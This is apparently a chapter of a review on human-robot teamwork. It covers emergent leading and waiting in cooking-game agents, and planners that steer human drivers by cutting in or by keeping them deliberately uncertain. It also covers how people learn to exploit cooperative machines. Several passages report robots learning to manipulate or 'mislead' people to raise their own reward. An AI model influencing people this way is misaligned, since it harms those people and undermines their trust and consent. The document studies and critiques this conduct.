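It is hard to tell from these experiments whether people take a role because of their temperament or their partner's behaviour. In a simulation, researchers can change only the partner. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) did this with a version of Overcooked, a cooking game often used to study teamwork. Two cooks stand on opposite sides of a kitchen and have 40 time steps to deliver one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, and the cooks cannot talk.

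The researchers trained the cooks in levels:

1. They wrote three scripts, each of which always makes the same salad and takes no account of its partner. These are the level-0 agents.
2. They trained level-1 agents by reinforcement learning with all three scripts. A level-1 agent is not told which script it is working with and has to infer this from what its partner does.
3. They froze ten of these level-1 agents, so that they stopped learning, and trained a level-2 agent with them. The frozen agents could still respond to what their partner did, because their policies took the history of the interaction into account.

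Both cooks received 10 points for a delivered salad, 1 for progress on a recipe and 0.5 for handling a new object. They received nothing for waiting or taking the lead.

Biswas and colleagues also built a larger kitchen with six recipes, of which each level-1 agent could make only two. To find out who was leading, they recorded when each cook committed to a recipe, meaning when it first picked up an ingredient for the salad the pair eventually put on the plate.

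| | Every partner can make every recipe | Partners can make only some recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 agent commits after its scripted partner | 85.5% of episodes, typically 5 steps later | 94.0% of episodes, typically 16 steps later |
| Level-2 agent commits before its level-1 partner | 79.6% of episodes, typically 5 steps earlier | 88.1% of episodes, typically 12 steps earlier |

These roles suit the agents' partners. A level-1 agent works with a script that never changes its recipe, so it can succeed only by following that recipe, and it helps to wait and see which one it is. A level-2 agent works with partners that have learned to wait, so if it waited too, the cooking might never start. When the level-2 agent led in the smaller kitchen, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe in 84 per cent of episodes.

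An agent can be counted as waiting without standing still. If it immediately picks up the wrong ingredient and then switches to its partner's recipe, it is recorded as committing late. With three recipes, an agent that guessed at random straight away would guess wrong in two-thirds of episodes. The figure of 85.5 per cent is well above that, so guessing alone probably does not explain it, but some of the recorded waiting may be quick correction of mistakes. Waiting also did not clearly improve success. In the smaller kitchen, level-1 agents succeeded in 87.9 per cent of the episodes in which they waited and 86.2 per cent of those in which they committed first. The difference was larger in the other kitchen, at 92.6 against 84.4 per cent, but not statistically significant.

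When partners could make only some of the recipes, the level-2 agent also learned to probe them by picking up an ingredient and holding it while the partner responded. A partner that could use the ingredient typically picked up something suitable after 12 steps, and one that could not took 29. If the ingredient was wrong for the partner, the level-2 agent switched to a suitable one in 61 per cent of episodes. Only 21 per cent of those episodes ended in success, but none succeeded without a switch.

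When the researchers paired the level-2 agent with a partner that did nothing, the agent still picked up ingredients in every episode and tried different types in 56 per cent of them. They interpret this as probing, a search for something the partner can make. But the agent also earned half a point for touching a new object during training, which could also have encouraged this behaviour.

The strongest evidence that the partner shapes the role comes from changing who an agent trained with. Biswas and colleagues did this with four other learning methods. Agents trained only with the scripts committed first in 23 to 46 per cent of episodes with unfamiliar level-1 partners, compared with 73 to 94 per cent for those trained with level-1 agents. The learning method stayed the same within each comparison, so the difference came from the training partners.

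Leading is not enough when the partner may be unable to follow. The researchers also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no practice with these partners. When its partner could make any recipe, it succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes, compared with 82 per cent for the level-2 agent. When partners could make only some recipes, its success rate was 33 per cent, compared with the level-2 agent's 77 per cent. The language model improved over five episodes with the same partner, though, from 16 to 46 per cent.

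Biswas and colleagues use van Zoelen's vocabulary to describe the agents' behaviour, and present the match as a sign that nested training produces the kinds of co-adaptation found in human-robot teams. The match shows that waiting and taking the initiative can arise from a shared reward and a partner's behaviour, without human social habits, but not that people wait for the same reasons. A level-1 agent waits to find out what its partner is doing, whereas many people in the rock-clearing game waited to make the robot do something. The vocabulary is broad enough to describe both as waiting. The researchers also chose which patterns to look for and how to measure them.

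The training order also largely determined who would lead. Each agent learned with partners that had stopped learning, so no two agents shaped each other's habits. When Biswas and colleagues instead trained pairs together, the agents succeeded every time with their own partners but in only 18.75 per cent of episodes with agents from other pairs. Some agents from different pairs failed together even though they had learned to make the same salad. The pairs seem to have developed their own ways of coordinating, which agents from other pairs could not follow.

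The level-2 agent also worked well with people. In an online study, 25 participants played two rounds of five episodes with it and two with PACE, another adaptive agent. They delivered 79.6 per cent of the salads with the level-2 agent and 52.0 per cent with PACE, and their results improved over a round only with the level-2 agent. The analysis of who committed first covers only simulated partners, so it is not known whether the participants waited for the agent to lead.

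### Telling the partner about a pattern

In the rock-clearing game, people and robots often abandoned a pattern that had been working. Van Zoelen suspected that this happened partly because they had no way to talk about the pattern. In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, a related rescue study, researchers designed some of the exchanges between the partners in advance, and a colleague played the robot. These exchanges helped people understand what was going on, but they had not emerged from the teamwork.

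For her thesis, van Zoelen instead let people describe patterns that had formed during their own work. She designed a standard format for these descriptions and an interface where people could record a pattern by arranging boxes that stood for actions, objects and places. The robot could then carry out the pattern whenever the same situation came up. One recorded pattern, named "top brown", applies when a brown rock is on top of the pile. The person stands still above the pile while the robot picks up the rock and drops it on the right-hand side of the field.

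Teams that could record patterns improved more over time than teams that could not, and the people in them rated the collaboration much more highly. The performance advantage disappeared in more complex situations. The interface let teams preserve the roles that had emerged, but many people used it to take the lead and direct the robot, which van Zoelen says broke the mutual adaptation found in the other teams. People who could write down what the robot should do had little reason to wait and see what it did.

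A recorded pattern can also pass to people who had no part in creating it. Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026), in *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, collected 209 patterns from earlier studies and used a neural network to group similar ones. They chose a group of 38 in which teams had rescued the victim 42 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 27 per cent. They stored the most typical pattern from this group in the virtual robot's memory before the robot met a new partner.

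Twenty people each played eight rounds with this robot. Starting with the stored pattern raised the success rate from 25.7 to 41.3 per cent and shortened the task by an average of 283 seconds. The gains were largest at the beginning, when a new pair would otherwise still be working out who should do what.

The choice of pattern may explain much of this. The 38 patterns in the group list actions for the robot and none for the person, so the robot can act without waiting for a cue. Kim and colleagues tested only one of them, so it is hard to know whether the pattern's origin in earlier teamwork mattered or whether any sensible instruction to act early would have worked as well. For the new partners, the robot's opening move was no longer emergent, because the researchers had built it into the robot after an earlier team discovered it.

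## How a robot learns to steer the people around it

The level-2 cook in the Overcooked study led because its partners waited, although it earned no points for leading. A robot can learn to steer people in a similar way. If its reward depends on what a person does, and it can predict how the person will respond to each of its actions, it will choose an action partly for the response it expects. Sagheb and colleagues define influence as changing a person's behaviour in a way that raises the robot's own reward, so influence can leave the person better or worse off.

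A self-driving car is stuck behind a lorry while a human driver approaches in the next lane. The car can stay where it is or merge in front of the driver, who can keep going or brake. The car's reward depends only on its own travel time and collisions.

| | Driver keeps going | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Car stays | Car 4, driver 10 | Car 4, driver 6 |
| Car merges | Car −100, driver −100 | Car 9, driver 6 |

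If the car's software assumes that the driver will keep going even if the car merges, it predicts that merging will cause a crash, so the car doesn't merge and gets 4. If the software assumes that the driver will do whatever is best for themselves, it predicts that the driver will brake to avoid a crash. Merging is then worth 9, so the car merges, and the driver ends up with 6 instead of 10. Both versions of the car have the same reward, which has no term for braking, and differ only in how they predict the driver's behaviour.

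### The leader-follower model

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that works this way. Earlier autonomous cars usually predicted where other drivers would go and then kept out of their way, which made the cars overly defensive. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the experiments in full. In it, Sadigh argues that the obvious alternative, treating driving as a game in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning, is too hard to compute, and that people don't solve such games in everyday life.

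The researchers therefore used a simpler game, called a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower makes the best of it. The car leads and the human follows:

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = arg max over u_R of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

Here x₀ is the present situation, including both cars' positions and speeds. The terms u_R and u_H are the robot's and the human's planned steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and R_R and R_H are the total rewards each receives over that period. "Arg max" means the choice that gives the highest value, and a star marks that choice. The first line gives the human's best response to any plan the robot might adopt. The second gives the robot's best plan given that response. The robot carries out only the first step of its plan, observes the result, and plans again.

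To improve a plan, the software calculates how the robot's reward would change if it altered its actions slightly:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the robot's actions on its reward. The second is the indirect effect through the person, which is how much the person's actions affect that reward multiplied by how much those actions change in response to the robot's. A car that treats people as moving obstacles sets the second factor to zero, so it predicts no benefit from steering anyone. When neither factor is zero, the planner will choose an action that directly lowers the robot's reward if the resulting change in the person's behaviour raises it by more.

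The last factor is hard to obtain because the software has no formula for the person's best response. But that response is at a peak of R_H, where the slope is zero, and this is enough to work out how the peak moves when the robot's plan changes:

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The part in square brackets measures how sharply the peak curves. A driver who strongly prefers one speed has a sharp peak, so a given nudge moves them less.

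All of this requires an estimate of R_H. To get one, the researchers recorded people driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice. The estimate was the car's only learned component, and it stayed fixed during the experiment.

### Cars that cut in, blocked lanes and backed up

Ten licensed drivers tested the planner in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In each of three scenarios, Sadigh and colleagues compared two versions of the car. Both were rewarded for driving fast without colliding, and one was also rewarded for having a particular effect on the human.

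When the car got extra reward for slowing the human down, it merged in front of them and they braked. When it got extra reward for moving the human to the left or right, it placed itself across two lanes, and people went round it in the third. At an intersection, where the car got more reward if the human crossed first, it backed up slightly, and significantly more people went first than with the ordinary car. People's behaviour changed in the intended direction in all three scenarios, although in the first it did not match the model's prediction exactly.

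Nobody programmed the car to back up. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, explains that backing up makes crossing safer for the person, and therefore more attractive. The model does not represent communication, though a driver might take the movement as a polite "after you".

In these trials, the researchers specified the effect on the human and left only the manoeuvre to the planner. Removing the extra reward for that effect better tests whether steering can arise by itself. Sadigh did this with a simulated driver. The car's only task was to reach its destination quickly, and it still merged in front of the driver. This supports the argument from the equations, though the simulated driver was the same kind of reward-maximiser as in the planner's model.

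Like the car that Sagheb and colleagues tested, the planner also cannot predict that its influence will fade as people get used to it.

### Steering people to learn about them

A robot may also provoke a response because the response is informative. Some drivers are not paying attention, and cutting in front of them is dangerous. In a second set of experiments, Sadigh had the car estimate the probability that the driver was attentive, and added a term to its reward:

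reward = r_R + λ [H(b_t) − H(b_t+1)]

The car's ordinary reward is r_R, and b_t is the set of probabilities it assigns to the different kinds of driver at time t. H measures the uncertainty in those probabilities, so the term in brackets is the uncertainty the car removes by seeing what the driver does next. The weight λ sets how much this information counts relative to r_R.

The resulting car edged towards the driver's lane, braked lightly in front of them or inched into an intersection. An attentive driver was more likely to react than a distracted one. Eight people drove with it, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified whether they were paying attention more accurately than one that only watched, and it tended to retreat when the driver was distracted. But Sadigh also found that the ordinary reward did not always keep the car safe.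 During the experiments, it sometimes came dangerously close to the human's car or hit it.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, extend this idea to other tasks. They look for "critical decision points", situations where people with different goals would do different things next. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing batter, so watching them mix reveals little about which they are making. A robot that helps with the batter will see sooner whether the person reaches for a frying pan or a muffin tin.

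To find such points, the robot predicts what a person would do next under each possible goal and adds up the differences between those predictions. It then plans several moves ahead, balancing progress on the task against the chance of reaching a situation that reveals the person's goal. In simulation and on physical robots, this approach identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. The robot needs a list of possible goals in advance, and it assumes the person will not change goals during the task.

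The method can help a person or work against them, depending on the task. Ghose and colleagues used it in a shared cooking task, where understanding the person's goal sooner lets the robot help sooner, and in a game of hide-and-seek, where it lets the robot catch the person sooner.

### Steering what a partner will do next time

The leader-follower car needs a model of the human's reward and plans only a few moments ahead. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent). A robot using LILI needs no such model and can learn to influence how its partner will behave in later encounters.

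LILI assumes that the partner follows one strategy throughout an encounter and may switch to another before the next. The robot never observes the strategy directly. It represents it with a latent strategy z, a summary made up of eight numbers, and learns as follows:

1. **Encode the last encounter.** After encounter i, the robot has a record τⁱ of the situations it was in, the actions it took and the rewards it received. A neural network called the encoder turns this record into zⁱ⁺¹, a prediction of the partner's strategy in the next encounter.
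2. **Test the prediction.** A second network, the decoder, uses zⁱ⁺¹ to predict what will follow from each of the robot's actions in the next encounter, including the rewards. Its errors are used to train both networks, so z comes to capture whatever about the partner affects the robot.
3. **Choose actions.** The robot's policy takes both the current situation and z into account, so the robot can act differently with a partner it expects to behave differently.
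4. **Count later encounters too.** The robot adjusts its policy to maximise its total reward over all encounters:

max Σ γⁱ E[ Σ R(s, zⁱ) ]

The inner sum adds up the rewards R within encounter i. Each reward depends on the situation s and the partner's strategy zⁱ. E is the expected value, and the outer sum adds the expected rewards across encounters, with γ as the discount factor.

The formula has no term for influence, but the robot's behaviour in one encounter helps shape its partner's strategy in the next. The robot can therefore do better overall by accepting a slightly worse result now if this leads its partner to a more favourable strategy.

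Xie and colleagues built a version called LILI (no influence) to separate predicting a partner from steering one. It has the same kind of encoder but maximises only the reward from the current encounter.

The difference is easiest to see in a simulated chase. The robot is a point that has 50 time steps to get close to a target on a circle. It cannot see the target, and its reward at each step is the negative of its distance from the target. Before the next encounter, the target moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) around the circle, clockwise if the robot finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. The robot always starts from the same place, which is closer to some parts of the circle than others.

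The version without influence learned to reach the target accurately but ignored whether it finished inside or outside the circle, so the target could move far from the robot's start. The full version learned to miss slightly on purpose. Once the target is near the robot's start, the robot can finish just inside the circle in one encounter and just outside it in the next, so that the target moves back and forth over the same short stretch. Each miss lowers the reward a little, but the robot avoids the long journeys. The full version's final reward was −0.72, close to the −0.54 of a robot that could see the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored about −5.

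The target was easy to trap because it reacted only to the last encounter. When Xie and colleagues made it respond to what the robot had done in most of the last five encounters, LILI's reward fell to −1.74. With eleven encounters, the reward fell to −4.49, not much better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect people to rely on short histories, which would make them easier to steer. That may be true of quick games, but some people in the corridor experiment drew on what they had learned about the robot in a previous task.

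The robot must also have something to gain from steering. In a simulated driving task, the other car always moved into the lane that the robot had last used to overtake. The robot could therefore influence the other car's lane, but both lanes were equally good for the robot, so the full version did no better than the version without influence.

### Air hockey against a script and a person

Xie and colleagues also tested LILI with two physical robot arms playing air hockey. The learning robot blocked, and the other arm shot to the left, middle or right. The blocker could see how far away the puck was but not which side it was heading for, so it had to predict the shot from earlier ones. The striker followed a script that chose the next target based on its last shot and which side of the blocker the puck had ended up on.

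| Blocker | Opponent | Shots blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Moving at random | Scripted robot | 18% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Scripted robot | 44% of the last 100 |
| Full LILI | Scripted robot | 91% of the last 100 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | One human expert | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| LILI without influence | One human expert | 29 of 40 (73%) |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a robot that guarded only one half of the table. LILI scored much higher, but it could have done so just by predicting where the next shot would go. The evidence that it steered the striker comes from a test in which the researchers gave the blocker a bonus for stopping shots on the left. Against the version of LILI that ignored its influence on the striker, the striker shot in all three directions about equally often. Against full LILI, it shot left 41 per cent of the time. The striker's script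 never chose the same target twice in a row, so no blocker could have raised that share above about 50 per cent over a long run. Steering raised the average reward per shot from 1.0 to 1.15.

The script shows how this could work. If the striker shoots left and the blocker stops slightly to the right of the puck, the next shot goes to the middle. If the blocker does the same again, the next shot goes left. A blocker that always stops slightly to the same side of the puck can therefore keep the striker alternating between left and middle.

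The way full LILI learned to steer the scripted striker may also explain why Xie and colleagues could not test it properly with people. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which left the puck to one side of the robot, and this determined the script's next shot. But the robot failed more often against people, whose shots were less exact. The researchers attribute this to brittleness and suggest training against a less precise opponent.

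The comparison with a human therefore used the version of LILI without influence. One expert practised for ten minutes and then took 40 shots against each robot, aiming away from where it had last blocked, much as the scripted opponent had. The result suggests that predicting a changing opponent can help against a person who follows a similar pattern, but it provides no evidence that LILI can steer people. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with at least ten participants, but pandemic restrictions prevented it.

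### When steering helps the person too

Steering is easiest to defend when the robot's reward is the person's benefit. Dragan describes a robot that hands objects to people who then have to put them somewhere. People tend to choose the grip that is most comfortable at the handover, even if it means twisting their arm later. The robot's reward is their comfort over the whole task, so it changes their choice by holding the object in a way that makes the most comfortable initial grip also work well at the end.

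On the road, the person who is steered is often not the one who benefits. In the lorry example, the car gains 5 points and the driver loses 4, so the total goes up even though the driver is worse off.

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) applies the leader-follower model to a goal with more public benefit. Autonomous cars can follow one another more closely than human drivers can, so a road holds more traffic when they travel in groups. In simulation, autonomous cars induced human drivers to change lanes or make room so that these groups could form. The researchers acknowledge that optimising a car's reward in this way can implicitly "manipulate" drivers.

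By their calculations, the best arrangement of cars can at most double a road's capacity compared with the worst assignment of cars to lanes. Much of that gain can come from sorting cars into the right lanes. On a three-lane road, also putting the cars within each lane in the best order adds at most 20 per cent. A road authority would have to decide whether that further gain justified the extra manoeuvres around human drivers, who would be inconvenienced for the benefit of everyone on the road.

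### Courteous planning

One response is to make the robot pay for the trouble it causes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that as planners improved, cars were going from too timid to too aggressive, because their rewards covered only their own safety and efficiency. They proposed adding a courtesy term to the car's costs:

C_R = C_self + λ_c × max(0, C_H − C_alt)

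C_self is the car's own cost. C_H is the cost of the human's journey given the car's plan, and C_alt is the cost of that journey in some alternative situation. The difference between C_H and C_alt is the inconvenience the car causes, and λ_c sets its weight. The "max" means that the car is penalised for making the human worse off than in the alternative but not rewarded for making them better off.

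In the lorry example, the driver loses 4 points if the car merges. With λ_c = 1, merging is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to the car, more than the 4 it would get by staying behind the lorry, so it cuts in. With λ_c = 1.5, merging is worth only 9 − 1.5 × 4 = 3, so the car stays behind the lorry.

In Sun and colleagues' simulations, a more courteous car left a larger gap when it merged, or merged behind the human if the human was going faster. When turning left, it waited for an oncoming driver instead of forcing them to brake. Adding the courtesy term also brought the model's predictions closer to recorded human driving, which suggests people give some weight to the trouble they cause others.

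The choice of alternative can reverse what counts as courteous. Suppose a human is about to turn right into the path of an autonomous car coming from the left. If the alternative is a road without the car, or a car that does everything it can to help, the human could have turned immediately, so the courteous car slows down to let them go. If the alternative is a car that keeps its speed, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the courteous car goes first, since this causes no extra inconvenience.

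The term is also limited by the car's estimate of what matters to the human. In the simulations, that estimate covered safety, speed, comfort and progress towards a destination, and the car looked only one second ahead. Its calculations would not account for whether the driver resented being pushed around or trusted autonomous cars less afterwards.

### What steering costs in trust

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) measured some of these effects with people. Thirty participants drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals while an autonomous car tried to merge into their lane. Each participant faced 20 merges with each of three versions of the car.

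All three versions estimated how likely the driver thought the car was to yield. The first version tried to make its intentions clear and tended to be accommodating. The second tried to keep the driver unsure of what it would do, on the theory that uncertain drivers are more cautious. The third switched between these approaches. It tried to keep the driver unsure when fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges had succeeded, or when the driver seemed to expect the car to yield. Unlike LILI, the second and third versions had an explicit reward for influence.

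People made the most progress in their lane against the accommodating car, and increasingly took advantage of it. The unpredictable car and the one that switched held them back about equally well. But on a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the accommodating car, 2 for the unpredictable car and 3 for the one that switched. Median comfort was 5 for the accommodating car, 2 for the unpredictable car and 4 for the one that switched. Switching therefore recovered some of the lost trust, but median trust was still below the middle of the scale.

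Mun and colleagues also tested in simulation whether unpredictability or assertiveness made drivers yield. A car that was assertive but predictable held simulated drivers back no better than the accommodating one. However, the researchers had programmed these drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive otherwise, so the result partly reflects that assumption. They also ran the switching version on a real vehicle, which merged in front of a human driver over ten encounters. The test shows that the software can run in real time, but it is too small to show how drivers in general would respond.

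The unpredictable car raises a different ethical problem from the car that backed up at the intersection. The car that backed up visibly changed the situation, so the driver could make a sensible decision about it. The unpredictable car benefits from the driver not knowing what it will do. A courtesy term that counts only braking and delay would miss this difference, as would a measure of how often the car merges successfully. Mun and colleagues found the loss of trust by asking the drivers.

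## How people learn to predict, avoid and exploit a robot

A robot's influence over people can weaken while its software stays the same, because people learn what it will do and plan around it. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) first reported the experiment in which drivers gradually stopped giving way to a simulated car that used the leader-follower planner.

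Forty-five people took part online, where they watched an animation of how each encounter began and then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, and earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

People often yielded to the car at first, but by the last encounter the online participants passed it significantly more often (p < .001). The change was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = .248), where people had rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. The in-person drivers made significantly more progress by the end in all three settings.

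Some of this could be general improvement at the game. To limit that effect, the researchers had people practise without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores. But that practice may not have taught them how to get round another car, and no comparison group faced a car that wasn't trying to slow them down.

### How much a driver needs to know

The lorry example shows why experience matters so much. The driver scores 10 for keeping going if the car backs off, 6 for braking and −100 for a crash. If the driver thinks the car will back off with probability p, keeping going is worth 10p − 100(1 − p). That beats braking only when p is above about 0.964, so a driver who knows little about the car should brake.

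Suppose the driver estimates p by adding one to the number of times the car has backed off, then dividing by the number of encounters plus two. The estimate starts at one half. After the car has backed off 26 times in a row, the estimate reaches 27/28, just over the threshold, and the driver stops braking. If the car had failed to back off once, the driver would need to see it back off 53 times. A robot that occasionally doesn't give way can therefore keep people cautious for much longer than one that always does.

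### Making the robot harder to predict

Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of making their car less predictable. One added random noise to its steering and acceleration, within limits meant to prevent crashes. Another rewarded it for following paths unlike its earlier ones. The third, called belief entropy, rewarded it for keeping people unsure of what it wanted:

total reward = Σ r_R + λ H(bⁱ⁺¹)

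The first term is the robot's ordinary reward, added up over encounter i. The belief bⁱ⁺¹ is the set of probabilities the person will assign, by the next encounter, to different accounts of the robot's aims, such as whether it aims to avoid a collision. H is the entropy of those probabilities, which measures the person's uncertainty. With two possible accounts, it is 1 bit when they seem equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one seems 90 per cent likely. The weight λ sets how much ordinary reward the robot will give up to keep the person uncertain.

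The robot cannot observe the person's belief, so it calculates what an observer would conclude from its behaviour:

bⁱ⁺¹ ∝ bⁱ × exp(R_R)

R_R is the reward the robot's behaviour would earn under each account of its aims. An account becomes more credible when the behaviour makes sense under it. The robot here earns reward by making the driver less certain about the robot, whereas Sadigh's car, which also had an entropy term in its reward, earned it by becoming more certain about the driver.

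Belief entropy held back all five kinds of simulated driver more than the original planner or added noise did. The researchers then tested it with a physical drone and 11 people, who walked back and forth across a room collecting blocks for a tower while the drone kept crossing their path. If a person insisted on going first, the drone had to reverse. Each person met two versions of the drone, 25 times each. The original version always yielded when the person came within a fixed distance, while the belief-entropy version switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance.

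The original drone spent significantly more time reversing (p < .001). The researchers counted encounters, not people, as separate observations in this test, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. They also did not test a drone that always used the shorter distance, which might also have reversed less, regardless of how predictable it was.

The evidence that people learned to exploit the original drone is even weaker. The drone reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, as would be expected if people were learning when it would yield, but the difference was not significant (p = .09).

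### Modelling how the person changes

The 2025 paper by Sagheb and colleagues includes the same drone results under a new name, so they count as one experiment. Its main addition is a more general model of the person:

a_H = π_H(s, z)

z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

In the first line, the person's action a_H depends on the situation s and on their current strategy z, such as driving defensively. In the second, the strategy changes in response to the robot's action a_R, following a set of rules φ. One rule might be that a driver becomes defensive whenever the car cuts in. In the third, the rules change too, so a driver whom the car has cut off too often may start speeding up instead. The leader-follower model and LILI leave out the third line, so they assume that people react to the robot but always by the same rules.

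The robot can observe the situation but not z or φ. It assigns probabilities to their possible values, updates these as it watches the person, and chooses actions partly for their effect on the person's later behaviour. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so the software approximates one.

One simulated driver switched from defensive to aggressive if the car had merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters, and switched back after a crash. A car that planned for this could merge in three of every six encounters without making the driver aggressive. Over 100 encounters, the new planner held the driver back more than the leader-follower planner did and caused fewer collisions. However, the new planner had an advantage because the researchers had given it the driver's two possible ways of behaving as its hypotheses.

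No such list exists for real people. Sagheb and colleagues tested the planner with 20 people, mostly young men, who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person encountered each of three other cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 encounters. One car used the new planner, one used the leader-follower planner, and the third added noise to the leader-follower planner's actions.

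All three planners slowed people down at first. Over the whole study, people made significantly less progress against the new planner than against either of the others. The new planner also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

People rated the new planner as harder to predict than the other two, and felt they had to change their behaviour more. All three cars had the same reward, with no bonus for being unpredictable. The researchers specified that the car should slow people down, and the unpredictability seems to have emerged from planning against people who adapt. Noise was a poor substitute for this planning, probably because a driver needs to know whether the car will give way, and small wobbles in its path barely hide that.

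### Should people be able to predict a robot?

Designers usually try to make a robot's intentions clear, and Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that belief entropy instead obscures them. The dispute involves safety, trust and consent, and the case for predictability is not equally strong on all three.

The best safety argument for predictability is that people can only keep clear of a robot if they can tell where it is going. Uncertainty also makes only some people more cautious. Thirteen drivers in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) described how they had responded to differences in other cars' behaviour. Seven had become more careful, but five had taken the initiative. One of the five tended to overtake cars that looked dangerous, to avoid being affected by their changes of speed.

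The opposing argument is that a vehicle that always stops teaches people to step in front of it. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, call the result the Freezing Robot Problem, because the vehicle may hardly move in a busy place. They programmed a small driverless vehicle to play a repeated version of the game of chicken. Whenever it and a pedestrian were on course to reach the same spot at the same time, it chose randomly between full speed and half speed every half second, with probabilities that depended on how far each had to go. It became more likely to slow down as they got closer, but the pedestrian could never be certain that it would yield.

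Twenty-seven people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. It moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger could stop it instantly by releasing a switch. Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts, but the experimenter kept adjusting the vehicle's starting position to produce close contests, so this percentage is a poor guide to who would normally go first. The experiment also had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison, so it does not show that randomness gets a vehicle through a crowd faster.

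The passenger had to make three emergency stops, each time because a pedestrian was deliberately testing whether the passenger would stop the vehicle. All three pedestrians said they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. People can exploit any guarantee that a robot will not hit them, however unpredictable its driving is otherwise. Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle might deter people by coming uncomfortably close, without any real risk of a collision. Pedestrians behaved as if a "crash" was only as bad as losing about three seconds, which fits the idea that they were avoiding an uncomfortable closeness more than an injury. But the vehicle was moving so slowly that they may not have been afraid.

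The evidence on trust supports predictability more clearly. In Mun and colleagues' merging experiment, people trusted the accommodating car far more than the one that kept them unsure. The best counterargument is that trusting the car partly means believing it will give way, and this belief also lets people take advantage of it. A car that people trusted somewhat less might get a fairer share of the road.

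The argument from consent is that people who can predict a robot can decide whether to go along with it. Belief entropy works only while people cannot work out the robot's objective, and Sagheb and colleagues themselves write that such robots may "mislead" people. One reply is that nobody consents to how other drivers behave, and that human drivers naturally vary. A car that slows down a speeding driver may also protect people who never agreed to the risk. But most human drivers do not vary their behaviour to stop others from learning about them.

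A predictable car need not be easy to exploit, though much of the dispute treats the two as the same. A car could reliably take its turn at a junction and give way when it is someone else's turn, so drivers would know what to expect and gain little by testing it. Mun and colleagues' assertive but predictable car had no advantage in simulation, but the simulated drivers were programmed to be cautious when uncertain. None of these studies tested a firm, predictable car with people over many encounters. Until someone does, the case for deliberately confusing people looks weak, especially given the 2025 paper's warning that cars which repeatedly cut in may make human drivers more aggressive.

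### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Knowing that a robot will give way changes what people do only if they are willing to take advantage of it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) measured this willingness in *Algorithm exploitation*, using nine online experiments with five economic games played for small sums of money. Each participant played one game, once, against either an anonymous person or an AI agent, a program that cooperated as often as people had in the same game. The results therefore concern people's attitudes to a machine they have just met, not habits they learn from dealing with it.

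In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or pass the decision to the second. The second player can give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and a player who betrays a cooperative partner also gets 100 points instead of 70.

| Game | Expected a human / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human / an AI |
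|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but they cooperated less with the AI in the first three games, where a player could gain by betraying a cooperative partner. In Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of that partner but gets 50 points instead of 100. People cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person in this game, so a wish to beat the machine cannot explain the lower cooperation in the other three.

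In the fifth game, Reciprocity, the second player could do the first a favour, which the first could return by sharing the proceeds. The second player earned no more than by refusing if the first returned the favour, and nothing if the first did not. When the favour came from another person, 43 per cent of people shared the proceeds, but only 22 per cent did when it came from an AI. Those who kept everything after a favour from an AI felt significantly less guilty than people who had done the same to a human.

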